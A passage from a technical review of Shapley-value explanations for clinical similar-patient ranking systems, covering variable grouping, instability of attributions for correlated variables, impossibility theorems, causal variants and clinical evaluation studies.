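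Grouping resolves much of the disagreement about why case A ranks above case B. Subtraction with the query patient as reference gave creatinine and urea −4 and 5, the conditional rule gave −2 and 3, and swapping gave 0 and 1. Each pair adds up to 1. When the two variables are grouped, every method gives kidney function 1 and age 1. The methods agree because the distance has no joint term linking age to the kidney variables, and age is uncorrelated with both. More generally, Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that the marginal and conditional rules give the same attribution to groups treated as players if the groups are independent of one another. Grouping does lose detail, since case A's shares of 8 for creatinine and −1 for urea become a single 7.

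Some researchers add up the individual Shapley values instead. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) sums the values of all model inputs derived from the same clinical variable. The sum can differ from the group's share as a single player when the group interacts with other variables. Suppose a coalition now earns 1 only if it contains both age and at least one kidney marker.

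| Method | Each kidney marker | Kidney function in total | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/12 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Kidney function as one player | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen value | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Age completes the combination unless it is the first of the four to arrive, so extra kidney markers raise age's Shapley value. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, prevents this. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* explains, it averages only over orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively, so the kidney markers all arrive before age in half of the orders and all after it in the other half. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes the same calculation as dividing the total among the groups and then dividing each group's share among its members.

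The Owen value stops the number of markers from affecting how credit is divided between groups, but it still splits each group's credit among its members. In the original kidney-marker game, it gives 1/3 to each marker and 1 to age, the same as the Shapley value. A display has to show the group totals to correct the impression that age matters most.

Someone must also choose the groups, and a poor choice can leave a variable with no credit. The pancreatitis measure gives 1 point when at least two of three findings match: typical pain, a high enzyme level in the blood, and a characteristic scan. Each finding has a Shapley value of 1/3. Grouping the blood test and the scan as "test results" changes the Owen values to 1/2 for each test and 0 for pain. The two tests are now always added one right after the other, so pain comes first or last and never supplies the second match. Naudot, Ganguly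 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dimensions of Power* that the Owen value violates symmetry between players in different groups, and that scores from different groupings are not comparable because each grouping defines a new game.

Software can propose groups, but people still have to decide how to group the variables. Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster variables by statistical dependence, which leaves the analyst to decide how much dependence is enough. *Shapley Sets* groups variables that interact in the payoff. With a weighted sum and a reference rule, it would find no groups, so the three kidney markers would stay separate. Naudot and colleagues recommend grouping variables only when they form a real unit that people would interpret or remove together, which in a hospital is a clinical judgement.

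### When the measure counts one condition three times

In the kidney-marker game, the payoff counts kidney function once, and the attribution makes it look minor. A similarity measure can instead overcount kidney function. If a designer gives creatinine, urea, cystatin C and age a weight of 1 each, kidney function gets three quarters of the total weight.

The table compares this measure with one that gives each kidney marker a weight of 1/3. The points are for a case that matches the query patient on every variable, with zero similarity as the reference.

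| Measure | Each kidney marker | Kidney function in total | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts kidney function once | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Counts kidney function three times | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The faulty measure produces the list that looks more balanced. Its four equal bars give a reader no reason to suspect that one condition dominates. Someone reading the other list may wrongly conclude that the system neglects the kidneys.

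Triple counting can change which patient ranks first. Suppose one case matches the query patient perfectly on all three markers but has a local similarity of 0.2 on age. A second case has 0.6 on each marker and 1 on age. With equal weights, the first case ranks first, with a score of 0.80 against 0.70. If kidney function counts once, the second case ranks first, with 0.80 against 0.60.

Under equal weights, each of the three kidney markers adds 0.4 points to the first case's lead, and age subtracts 0.8. Age has the largest bar, but kidney function decides the order. Grouping the markers makes this clear, with +1.2 for kidney function against −0.8 for age. The group total can't show that the weighting is a mistake, because a designer might want kidney function to count three times as much as age for a question about a drug that the kidneys clear. Someone has to compare the total with the intended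 weight.

A Mahalanobis distance largely avoids triple counting because it discounts correlated differences. If three standardised markers have correlations of 0.9 and a case differs from the query patient by one unit on each, the squared distance from the markers is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.9), or 1.07, compared with 3 if the measure ignored the correlations. With the query patient as reference, each marker's share is 0.36, while a one-unit difference in an uncorrelated age gets 1. So a distance that gives the two conditions about equal weight can still produce nearly the same misleading list as the kidney-marker game. The same adjustment for correlation raises the squared distance to 6.8 if only one marker differs by a unit and the other two match, so a single laboratory error could push a case far down the ranking.

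The Norwegian spine system weights the variables in its distance by their Shapley importances from a prediction model. Divided credit can help here, because if three redundant variables each get a third of the importance, the distance counts the condition they describe about once. But the weights then depend on how the model happened to divide the credit, and retraining can change that division.

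### Why no ranking of redundant variables satisfies everyone

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that a ranking of collinear (strongly correlated) variables cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts creatinine above urea whenever the model gives creatinine more importance. A stable ranking stays the same whenever the model is retrained. A complete ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

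The proof assumes that some trained model gives creatinine more importance than urea and another gives urea more. A complete ranking must put one variable ahead of the other. If creatinine is ahead, stability keeps it ahead for both models, but faithfulness to the second model requires urea to be ahead, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the program Lean.

The result depends on whether retraining really produces two models that rank the same two variables in opposite orders of importance. One argument that it does relies on symmetry. If exchanging the two variables leaves the data distribution unchanged, and the type of model has no built-in preference between them, then exchanging their roles in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with their importances reversed.

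Correlation alone does not make the order of two variables unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order had a flip rate of 48%, where 50% is the maximum. Average area and the average number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because their importances differ more. In a dataset of consumer loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. Stability also depends on the training procedure. The boosting program XGBoost gave identical rankings with every random seed when Caraker and colleagues turned off its random sampling of rows and columns.

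To estimate the size of the effect, they make further assumptions about gradient boosting, which builds a model from many decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones. All variables in a group have the same correlation ρ, different groups are independent, and a variable's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. The variable that the first tree uses takes all the signal it shares with the others. Its importance is then 1/(1 − ρ²) times theirs, or 5.3 times when ρ is 0.9. In their simulations, the ratio at that correlation was 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, so the formula is a rough guide at best. The impossibility theorem does not depend on any of these assumptions.

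Switching to the conditional rule doesn't guarantee a stable order. Miroshnikov and colleagues showed that conditional attributions change little between models with similar predictions, whereas marginal ones can change a lot. Caraker and colleagues proved that the impossibility still applies to conditional attributions when two variables have equal effects and symmetric causal positions. These results are compatible because a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal shares. The accompanying experiments didn't test the conditional rule, since they used the software's "interventional" setting, a version of the marginal rule.

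### How common the problem is, and what averaging does

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets and examined the pairs of variables with correlations above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with 20 or more variables. Six of the nine "healthcare-related" datasets were unstable, but those nine include one on software defects and one on biodegradable chemicals.

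The survey describes 68% as a conservative lower bound, because testing with 20 models detects a true flip rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But that detection rate is for a single pair, and a dataset counts as unstable if any one of its pairs crosses the threshold. By the survey's figures, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% crosses it 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with 30 such independent pairs would have about a 90% chance of being called unstable. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical ranking is unreliable.

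The proposed remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. It trains about 25 models, averages each variable's importance over them, and reports a tie when the difference between two averages is small relative to its variation between models. In simulations with correlated variables, DASH reduced flip rates from 16–19% to 3–4%. On the breast cancer data, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that a stability score rose from 0.339 to 0.925.

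Twenty-five models are not always enough. A flip rate of 5% requires about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average difference between two variables' importances and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, this is about 120 models, and the flip rate with 25 was still 30%. Caraker and colleagues report a flip rate of zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so there may have been only one possible set to average.

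A tie between two variables shows only that the models did not separate them, possibly because there were too few models. An average over 25 models describes the training procedure, but the clinician is using one model, which may rely heavily on creatinine and hardly at all on urea.

### Clinical studies of stability

Attributions can change even without retraining. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran the estimation on the same model and record. The order of the top variables changed substantially between runs, and sometimes the first variable changed too, even for confident predictions. Retraining can change attributions much more. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that 11% of pairs were unstable when Kernel SHAP was rerun on one neural network, compared with 87% across retrained networks.

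Recent clinical studies report moderate to very high stability, partly because they measure different things. *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* compared variable rankings for glucose prediction across training periods. Average rank correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 across six types of model. The same kinds of variable, such as the latest glucose readings, insulin and carbohydrates, stayed near the top, but the exact order changed.

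*Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, which predicts lasting nerve pain after shingles, found much steadier importances, which typically varied by less than 3% of their average over 100 random splits of the data. In *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, the same five variables were in the top five in at least 98 of 100 resampled datasets. Two of them overlap: the percentage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes. The test counts only membership in the top five, so these two could trade places in every sample without affecting the result.

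The closest study to a similar-patient system is *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis*, which uses distances to classify diabetes. Across five training folds, Kendall's tau for the order of the top five variables averaged 0.92 on one dataset and 0.88 on another. Swapping two adjacent variables in a list of five lowers tau by 0.2, so two folds differed by about half a swap on average. Glucose and body mass index held the top two places every time. The order of variables can therefore be stable in clinical data, but stability is easier to achieve when their importances clearly differ.

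### What carries over to a learned distance

Caraker and colleagues study variable importance in models that predict an outcome. Their contradiction requires only one number per variable in each model and a pair of variables whose order reverses between models. A learned distance can meet both conditions, for instance when each variable's number is its average share of the distance over many pairs of patients. The theorem then applies to the ranking of the variables.

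Whether reversals occur depends on how the system gets its distance. SupportPrim PT uses expert weights, so there is nothing to retrain. An inverse covariance matrix is calculated directly from the records and changes only when they do. Some methods that learn from labelled pairs of patients have a single best solution. If creatinine and urea are interchangeable in the data, that solution must weight them equally, so they tie instead of producing two models with opposite orders. New patients or new labels can still break the tie. Neural networks usually start from random weights, so retraining one on the same records can reverse the order.

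Redundant variables also let many distance measures fit almost equally well. If two patients nearly always differ by the same amount in creatinine as in urea, moving weight from one variable to the other barely changes any distance. The order of the variables can then flip while the list of patients stays nearly the same.

The exceptions are patients whose markers disagree. Suppose one training run gives the squared distance 3c² + a² and another gives 3u² + a², where c, u and a are the differences in creatinine, urea and age. Case B, with differences (2, 2, 1), has a squared distance of 13 in both runs. Case A, with differences (2, 1, 0), goes from 12 to 3, while a case with differences (1, 2, 0) goes from 3 to 12, so these two cases change places in the ranking.

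Explanations of single cases also differ in how easily they flip. Caraker and colleagues argue, under an independence assumption, that such explanations are on average at least as unstable as overall rankings. For a quadratic distance with the query patient as reference, the joint terms cancel when urea's share is subtracted from creatinine's, which leaves

φ(creatinine) − φ(urea) = M₁₁c² − M₂₂u²

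where M₁₁ and M₂₂ are the diagonal entries for creatinine and urea. In case A, this is 4M₁₁ − M₂₂, so creatinine keeps the larger share unless urea's entry grows to more than four times creatinine's. In case B, the differences are equal, and the slightest inequality between the entries decides the order.

The boosting formula, the 68% and the figure of 25 models do not apply to a hospital's own learned distance. The hospital would have to relearn that distance on resampled records and count how often the order reverses.

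Averaging, however, works well for distances. By additivity, the average of the attributions of 25 squared distances equals the attribution of their average, provided all use the same absence rule. If the hospital also ranks its patients by that average distance, the explanation describes the system that produced the list. This works only if the shares keep their signs. DASH averages absolute values, so it would count urea's −1 in case A as +1. Averaging also fails for ranks, because a case's average position in 25 lists can differ from its position in the list ordered by average distance.

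## What an attribution does and does not allow a clinician to infer

Suppose a display gives urea the largest share of case A's lead over case B, and the share is exact and stable. A clinician would still need a premise from outside the attribution to conclude that the similarity measure relies on urea, that a different urea result would change the ranking, that urea matters for this patient's outcome, or that urea causes the outcome.

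### "The measure relies on this variable"

A clinician can safely infer from a variable's nonzero share that the formula uses that variable if the share was computed under a reference or marginal rule. This inference is not safe under the conditional rule, which can give a nonzero share to a variable that the formula does not use. A zero share never proves that a variable is unused, because its effects can cancel.

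A clinician may take an attribution to mean something stronger, that the variable's value helped determine this particular result. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) compared Shapley values with a logical test of this idea. A set of variables is sufficient for a prediction if their values guarantee it, whatever values the other variables take. A variable is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any member were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

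One example is a decision tree with four yes/no variables that outputs 1 only if the first variable is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For a patient with 0 on all four, the last three zeros alone guarantee an output of 0, so the first variable is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, while each of the other three gets −0.12.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no variables. They counted a function as having a problem if the problem occurred for any of its 16 possible inputs. Their totals also give the percentage of individual inputs affected, which is much lower for the more serious problems.

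| Problem | Functions affected | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant variable has a nonzero share | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant variable has a larger share than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant variable has a share of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant variable has the largest share, ignoring signs | 1.90% | 0.16% |

Clinical models are not random yes/no functions, so these figures don't measure how often the problems occur in practice. But the problems extend beyond a few contrived functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant variables can outrank relevant ones in functions of arbitrarily many yes/no variables. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) also gives a model with a continuous range of outputs in which one variable alone determines the result, yet that variable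 gets a share of 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.5.

One reply is that the shares correctly measure how each variable contributes to the difference between this patient's output and the average. In the decision tree, the output can be 1 only when the first variable is 0, so learning that this variable is 0 raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The variable therefore helps to explain the difference, even though it plays no part in guaranteeing the patient's output.

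Marques-Silva and Huang had called Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", but *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the problem entirely to the payoff. It keeps the Shapley value and proposes a payoff of 1 if a coalition is sufficient for the output and 0 if it isn't. In the decision tree, the three relevant variables then get 1/3 each and the first gets 0. For numerical outputs, the designer has to decide how large a change counts as a different result. Shares of the new payoff can also be much harder to compute. For some Boolean circuits, computing exact shares takes polynomial time when the payoff is the average output but is NP-hard with the new payoff. Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid this by checking sufficiency against a sample of records instead of all possible inputs.

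A clinician can learn little from the new payoff about the order of the two cases in the kidney example. Suppose the payoff is 1 if a coalition of case B's values keeps B behind case A, whatever B's other values are. Any two of the three values do this and no single one does, so creatinine, urea and age get 1/3 each. If the program varies case A's values instead, only all three together guarantee that A stays ahead of B, and each again gets 1/3. Every variable is relevant, but the shares no longer show how much each one adds to the distance.

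### "Changing it would change the ranking"

This conclusion requires the share to track how the output responds when one variable changes and the rest stay the same. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the share need not do this for flexible models. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is their name for efficiency with the average output as the baseline. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of one-variable functions, each variable's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

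A similarity score that uses only age illustrates the proof. Suppose two versions of the score both equal 10 for a 60-year-old and average 7 over the population, so age's share is 3 in both. Near age 60, one score could rise with age while the other falls, if their values at other ages keep the averages equal. The share depends on the population average, which includes patients far from 60, so it does not show whether the score rises or falls with age near 60.

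The theorem treats the clinician's inference as a diagnostic test. The clinician sees only the shares and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the current value, such as rising or falling. For any decision rule, the sensitivity and specificity guaranteed across all the models add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The result requires a class of models that can combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks can, and a reference population that includes values outside the local range.

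Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether its attribution predicted either the direction in which the output changed or unusual sensitivity of the output to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the current input sometimes did much better on tabular data. As a medical example of the mistake, Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who analysed cancer-trial eligibility rules and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio.

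The theorem concerns the worst case in a rich class of models, and a hospital may know that its measure is simpler. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models, and their theorem doesn't cover quadratic distances either. With the query patient as reference, a variable's share of the squared distance is half the slope of that distance in the variable, multiplied by the difference between the two patients' values. Case A's urea has a share of −1 and a difference of 1, so the slope is −2, and a small rise in its urea would bring the case closer. If the two patients have the same urea, however, the share is zero whatever the slope. For example, a case with differences of (2, 0, 0) in creatinine, urea and age has a urea share of zero, yet raising its urea by one unit cuts the squared distance from 12 to 7.

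The sign of a share can give the wrong direction even when the model is simple. Bilodeau and colleagues also considered one-variable models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable reference population, the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

Even the correct slope is not enough to determine whether changing a feature would change the ranking. Urea and creatinine have the largest shares of case B's squared distance, 4 each, but no change to case B's urea alone would move it ahead of case A. The best possible urea value would reduce case B's squared distance from 9 to 7.67, and case A's is 7. Age has a share of zero in case A's squared distance, yet an age difference of 1.5 units would raise that squared distance to 9.25 and put case A behind case B.

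A *counterfactual explanation* states a change in the inputs that would alter the result, so the clinician does not have to infer one from an attribution. Marques-Silva and Huang define a related idea, a contrastive explanation, as a smallest set of variables that could change the prediction if their values were free to vary. For case B to overtake case A, that set must contain two of case B's three variables.

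A clinician is more likely to wonder about an error in the current patient's results, which would change the distance to both cases. For each of the patient's values, the table shows the two attributions of case A's lead and the change that would put case B first.

| Variable | Share by subtraction | Share by swapping | Change that puts case B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | −4 | 0 | Fall of more than 0.5 |
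| Urea | 5 | 1 | Rise of more than 0.33 |
| Age | 1 | 1 | Rise of more than 1 |

Swapping gives creatinine an attribution of zero, yet it would take a smaller error in the query patient's creatinine than in their age to reverse the order of the two cases. If the query patient's creatinine were lower, both cases would differ from it by more, and case B's higher urea would be more consistent with that larger difference.

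Finding these thresholds only requires changing a value and sorting the list again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach for other models, but broad questions can take many evaluations. For example, their method needs about 20,000 evaluations to detect a model's response to any of ten inputs more than 90% of the time without false alarms. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change.

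Counterfactual explanations do not divide case A's lead among the variables. Their thresholds also describe changes to the record, which may differ from changes in the patient. For example, lowering only the recorded creatinine by 0.6 would put case B first. But if fluids for dehydration lowered the patient's creatinine and urea by 0.6 each, case A's lead would grow from 2 to 3.2.

### "It matters for this patient's outcome"

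A similarity measure ranks past patients but does not predict outcomes. A variable that drives the ranking is relevant to the outcome only if patients with similar values of it tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose the risk of needing dialysis depended only on creatinine. Cases A and B have the same creatinine, so they would be equally good precedents for that risk. Swapping still attributes all of case A's lead to urea and age, which would have no bearing on the risk.

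The premise must also hold for the outcome in question. The Norwegian spine system takes its weights from a model of disability, so they give some reason to think that the heavily weighted variables matter for disability, but none to think that they matter for wound infection.

A hospital can test the premise on past patients by predicting each one's outcome from the most similar patients, with and without the variable in the measure. Fang and colleagues made a similar comparison for all the clinicians' weights together and found that they improved the predictions. This supports the weights as a set, but not the weight on any one variable.

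Measuring a variable's importance by leaving it out can also understate that importance. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in cancer research. Genetic data often add little to a prediction that already uses clinical variables, which can make up for missing genetic data when the two are correlated. Researchers may therefore conclude too quickly that genes are irrelevant to the disease. Redundant kidney markers can also make up for one another, so a hospital should test them by removing them together, not one at a time.

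### "It is a cause"

A variable can predict an outcome well without causing it, and its share can even have the opposite sign from its real effect. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how a large breakfast can appear to protect against diabetes. In their simulated example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has already eaten. The reading is

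glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Carbohydrate is the amount eaten at breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake and diabetes are independent, so breakfast has no effect on the risk.

If a patient eats 100 units of carbohydrate at breakfast, the expected glucose reading afterwards is 125 without diabetes and 165 with it. A reading of 145 is exactly halfway between the two, so it is no evidence either way, and the probability of diabetes stays at 15%. Someone who knew the glucose reading but not the breakfast would put the probability at 81%.

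With these probabilities as payoffs, carbohydrate adds nothing if it joins first and lowers the probability from 0.81 to 0.15 if it joins after glucose. Its Shapley value is therefore −0.33, and glucose gets +0.33. Carbohydrate's value is negative because the breakfast is another explanation for the high glucose, but a clinician might wrongly infer that the breakfast had lowered the patient's risk. Glucose is a common effect, or *collider*, of breakfast and diabetes, so among patients with the same glucose, those who ate more carbohydrate are less likely to have diabetes, although the two causes are unrelated in the whole population.

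A list of similar patients can create the same impression without any attribution. If a system retrieves cases with glucose close to 145, about 81% of them will have diabetes, but only about 15% of those with a breakfast of about 100 units will.

Martin and Haufe's remedy, the causal-context (cc-) Shapley value, treats the variable under study as observed and the other variables in the coalition as set by intervention, which fixes their values regardless of their usual causes. If a drip held every patient's glucose at 145, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing the size of the breakfast would not help predict diabetes. Carbohydrate's share is therefore zero. Glucose's share stays at +0.33, because fixing the breakfast does not change how informative the glucose reading is about diabetes.

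These shares add up to 0.33, but the patient's probability of diabetes is exactly average, so the efficiency axiom requires them to add up to zero. The method breaks this axiom because it treats the variable under study differently from the others, so a coalition has no single payoff. A cc-Shapley value also does not measure causal effect. Glucose has a large share here even though diabetes raises glucose, not the other way round.

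Causal Shapley values set all the variables in a coalition by intervention and use the model's average output as the payoff. Martin and Haufe found that carbohydrate still gets a negative share, −0.35 for this patient. This correctly describes the model, which lowers its estimate when someone enters a larger breakfast without changing the glucose reading. It is wrong only if read as a statement about the disease. The do-Shapley variant uses the real outcome instead of the model's output. Neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes in this example, so both get zero.

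Asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional rule but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so carbohydrate always comes before glucose. For this patient both shares are zero, because the breakfast gives no information about diabetes and the glucose reading adds none once the breakfast is known. If the same reading had followed a breakfast of 20 units, glucose would get +0.85 and carbohydrate would still get zero.

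| Method | Carbohydrate | Glucose | Sum | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, conditional rule | −0.33 | +0.33 | 0 | None |
| Causal Shapley value | −0.35 | +0.35 | 0 | How the variables affect one another |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | 0 | 0 | 0 | Which variables come before which |
| do-Shapley value | 0 | 0 | 0 | How the variables and the outcome affect one another |
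| cc-Shapley value | 0 | +0.33 | +0.33 | How the variables and the outcome affect one another |

The asymmetric method needs the least knowledge because it can leave some variables unordered. Van de Wiel and colleagues used it to study relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. They assumed that genes affect disease stage and not the reverse, but did not order age, sex or tumour site relative to either. With genes, disease stage and one of these background variables, this assumption leaves three of the six possible orders. The method then credits genes with effects that work through disease stage, and in a simulation their importance clearly rose. Because the result depends on the assumed order, it cannot be used as evidence for that order.

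Martin and Haufe object that the asymmetric method treats causes and effects of the outcome inconsistently. Suppose diabetes raises blood glucose, which in turn puts glucose in the urine. The method must add blood glucose first, so urine glucose gets no credit if it provides no further information about diabetes. But when a variable causes the outcome through an intermediate step, the method adds that variable before the intermediate step and gives it credit.

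Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to the fixed order for another reason. A cause that always joins before its effect can never get credit for what the two achieve together. They also reject the conditional rule and causal Shapley values, because both can credit an effect with influence that belongs to its cause. Their own method, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows of a causal diagram as the players, instead of the variables. They call it the only method with four properties they consider essential, which is a weak argument for anyone who doesn't already accept those properties. DAG-SHAP also needs a complete diagram of how the variables affect one another.

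Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley values in a second simulation, in which a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. Glucose and average blood sugar both rise with body mass index and with diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index look protective, while cc-Shapley values give it the right sign. In real measurements of eight proteins, cc-Shapley values agreed better than ordinary ones with each protein's separate association with the target protein. Nobody knows the correct attributions for those data, so this result shows that the two methods differ in practice but not that the cc-Shapley values are correct.

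All these simulations start from a known causal diagram. A clinician could draw the diagram for breakfast and glucose from general knowledge, but each of the 406 pairs of variables in SupportPrim PT might need an arrow. Martin and Haufe also assume that the data include every common cause of the variables. If unrecorded frailty raises both pain and the risk of a poor recovery, pain can get a cc-Shapley share without affecting recovery.

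A similarity measure does not predict an outcome, so anyone using do-Shapley or cc-Shapley values to learn about a disease would first have to choose an outcome and model it. Explaining the distance alone requires no such model because, as Janzing and colleagues argued, intervening on the input fields amounts to using the marginal rule.

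## Evidence from clinical tests and from people who read attributions

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new patient by finding the most similar patients in a reference set and taking a vote among their labels. VeriStrat, a blood test used in lung cancer, works this way, and laboratories have run it on more than 40,000 patient samples. In *Explaining multivariate molecular diagnostic tests via Shapley values*, Roder, Maguire and colleagues (2021) calculated exact Shapley values for the test and compared them with the output of standard explanation software.

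The test uses eight variables, each the strength of a signal in one region of a mass spectrum of the patient's blood. The program compares the patient's sample with 26 reference samples and finds the seven nearest. Of the 26, thirteen are labelled Poor and came from patients whose cancer progressed rapidly on the drug gefitinib. The other thirteen are labelled Good and came from patients whose disease stayed stable for a long time. Roder and colleagues analysed 256 patients from a later trial, in whom the correlations between the eight variables ranged from 0.310 to 0.996.

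They calculated each coalition's payoff by measuring distances on that coalition's variables alone and repeating the vote among the seven nearest samples. A Good result counted as 1, a Poor result as −1 and the empty coalition as 0. Eight variables have only 256 coalitions, so they could calculate every payoff.

For 39% of the Good results and 19% of the Poor ones, all eight variables had an equal share of 1/8. The shares were equal because every coalition, even a single variable, gives the same label as the full set, as with the redundant kidney markers. A clinician who saw eight small, equal bars might think the result needed all eight measurements, when any one of them would have produced it.

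The shares were less even in the other patients. Two variables related to inflammation usually had the largest shares, which were equal in 246 of the 256 patients. The other ten patients were close to the boundary between Good and Poor, where the two shares could even have opposite signs. VeriStrat measures each blood sample three times. The shares from the first two measurements agreed closely for most patients, but not for those near the boundary.

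Roder and colleagues also calculated interaction indices and found them hard to interpret. When every coalition gives Good, the Shapley-Taylor index assigns 1 to each of the eight variables and −1/4 to each of the 28 pairs. The total is 8 − 7 = 1, as it should be, and the negative values correctly show that the variables duplicate one another. But a reader who didn't know this would wonder why all 28 pairs have negative values when every variable supports the result.

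### How far the SHAP values departed from the exact ones

SHAP software keeps all eight variables in the distance and fills in values for the absent ones. Roder and colleagues tried three versions of this, all using the 26 reference samples. The last column of the table is the square root of the mean squared difference, which is on the same scale as the shares.

| Version | How it fills in absent values | Mean squared difference from exact shares | Square root |
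|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Marginal rule | 0.0455 | 0.21 |
| Gaussian | Conditional rule, assuming a joint normal distribution | 0.0263 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian copula | Conditional rule, assuming only normal dependence | 0.0243 | 0.16 |

The typical difference is larger than an equal share, which is 0.125. Kernel SHAP gave almost all the credit to the two inflammation variables and missed every patient whose exact shares were equal. Roder and colleagues think this happened because these two variables have the largest values and because the marginal rule combines values that never occur together in patients. The other two versions came closer, but they had to estimate the relationships among eight variables from 26 samples, and a covariance matrix for eight variables has 36 distinct entries.

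They treat the differences as approximation errors and conclude that SHAP violates the symmetry axiom, because it gives unequal shares to two variables that are interchangeable in every coalition. But those variables are interchangeable only in the game where absent variables are dropped from the distance calculation. When the program fills in values for absent variables instead, the payoffs change, and the two variables may no longer be interchangeable. The study therefore shows how much the rule for absent variables can matter in a real clinical test, but it can't separate that effect from errors in estimating the shares.

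Which game is appropriate depends on the question. Dropping variables shows what the test would have reported with fewer measurements, while filling them in shows how the actual test, which always uses all eight, responds to its inputs. A clinician who asks why this test gave this result is asking something closer to the second question, although the exact values apply to the first.

LIME fits a simple model to altered records near the patient's own, but for most patients, all nearby records have the same label, so the model has nothing to learn. Roder and colleagues had to include records so far away that the explanations hardly varied from patient to patient.

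In all these calculations, the payoff is the label, not the order of the reference samples. All seven nearest neighbours could change without affecting the label, as long as the majority stayed the same. The study therefore explains a decision made from similar patients, but not why those patients were the most similar. All its authors worked for Biodesix, which holds the patents on VeriStrat, though they criticise the explanation software, not a competing test. They left the question of how to present the shares to physicians and patients for later research.

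Pawar, O'Reilly and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Explainability*, built a dashboard that lets users choose which patients supply the absent values. They demonstrated it on a heart disease classifier with 297 patient records. Kendall's tau between the usual ranking of variables and the rankings from three other choices of patients was between 0.67 and 0.69, so about one pair of variables in six changed order. One patient had a value of 1 for major vessels, the same as the average in the training data, which made the variable's positive attribution hard to understand. The average was 2 among patients whom the model classified differently, and using those patients as the reference made the comparison clear. Pawar and colleagues planned studies with health professionals but had not yet tested whether the dashboard helped users.

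### Explanations of rankings and of similar cases

An attribution may affect how much people trust a system, how often they agree with it, how well they understand it, and how often they decide correctly. Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others. For example, someone who trusts a system more may follow its mistakes more often.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given clinicians Shapley attributions of a similar-patient ranking. The closest experiments tested either attributions for rankings of things other than patients, or similar cases shown without Shapley values.

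Pliatsika and colleagues tested ShaRP, their method for attributing ranks, on 13 people at a university: six doctoral students, three postdoctoral researchers, two professors and two research staff. Seven saw attributions for the ranks of computer science departments, and six saw attributions for the departments' scores. Each person answered 22 questions, of which 12 were about the rank of one department, six were about why one department ranked above another, and four were about patterns across the list.

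The rank group answered 73% of the questions correctly and the score group 67%, a difference of about one question per person. Average confidence was 4.15 out of 5 in the rank group and 3.90 in the score group. With so few people, a couple of strong participants could account for the gap. No group worked without attributions, so the study cannot show that either kind helped.

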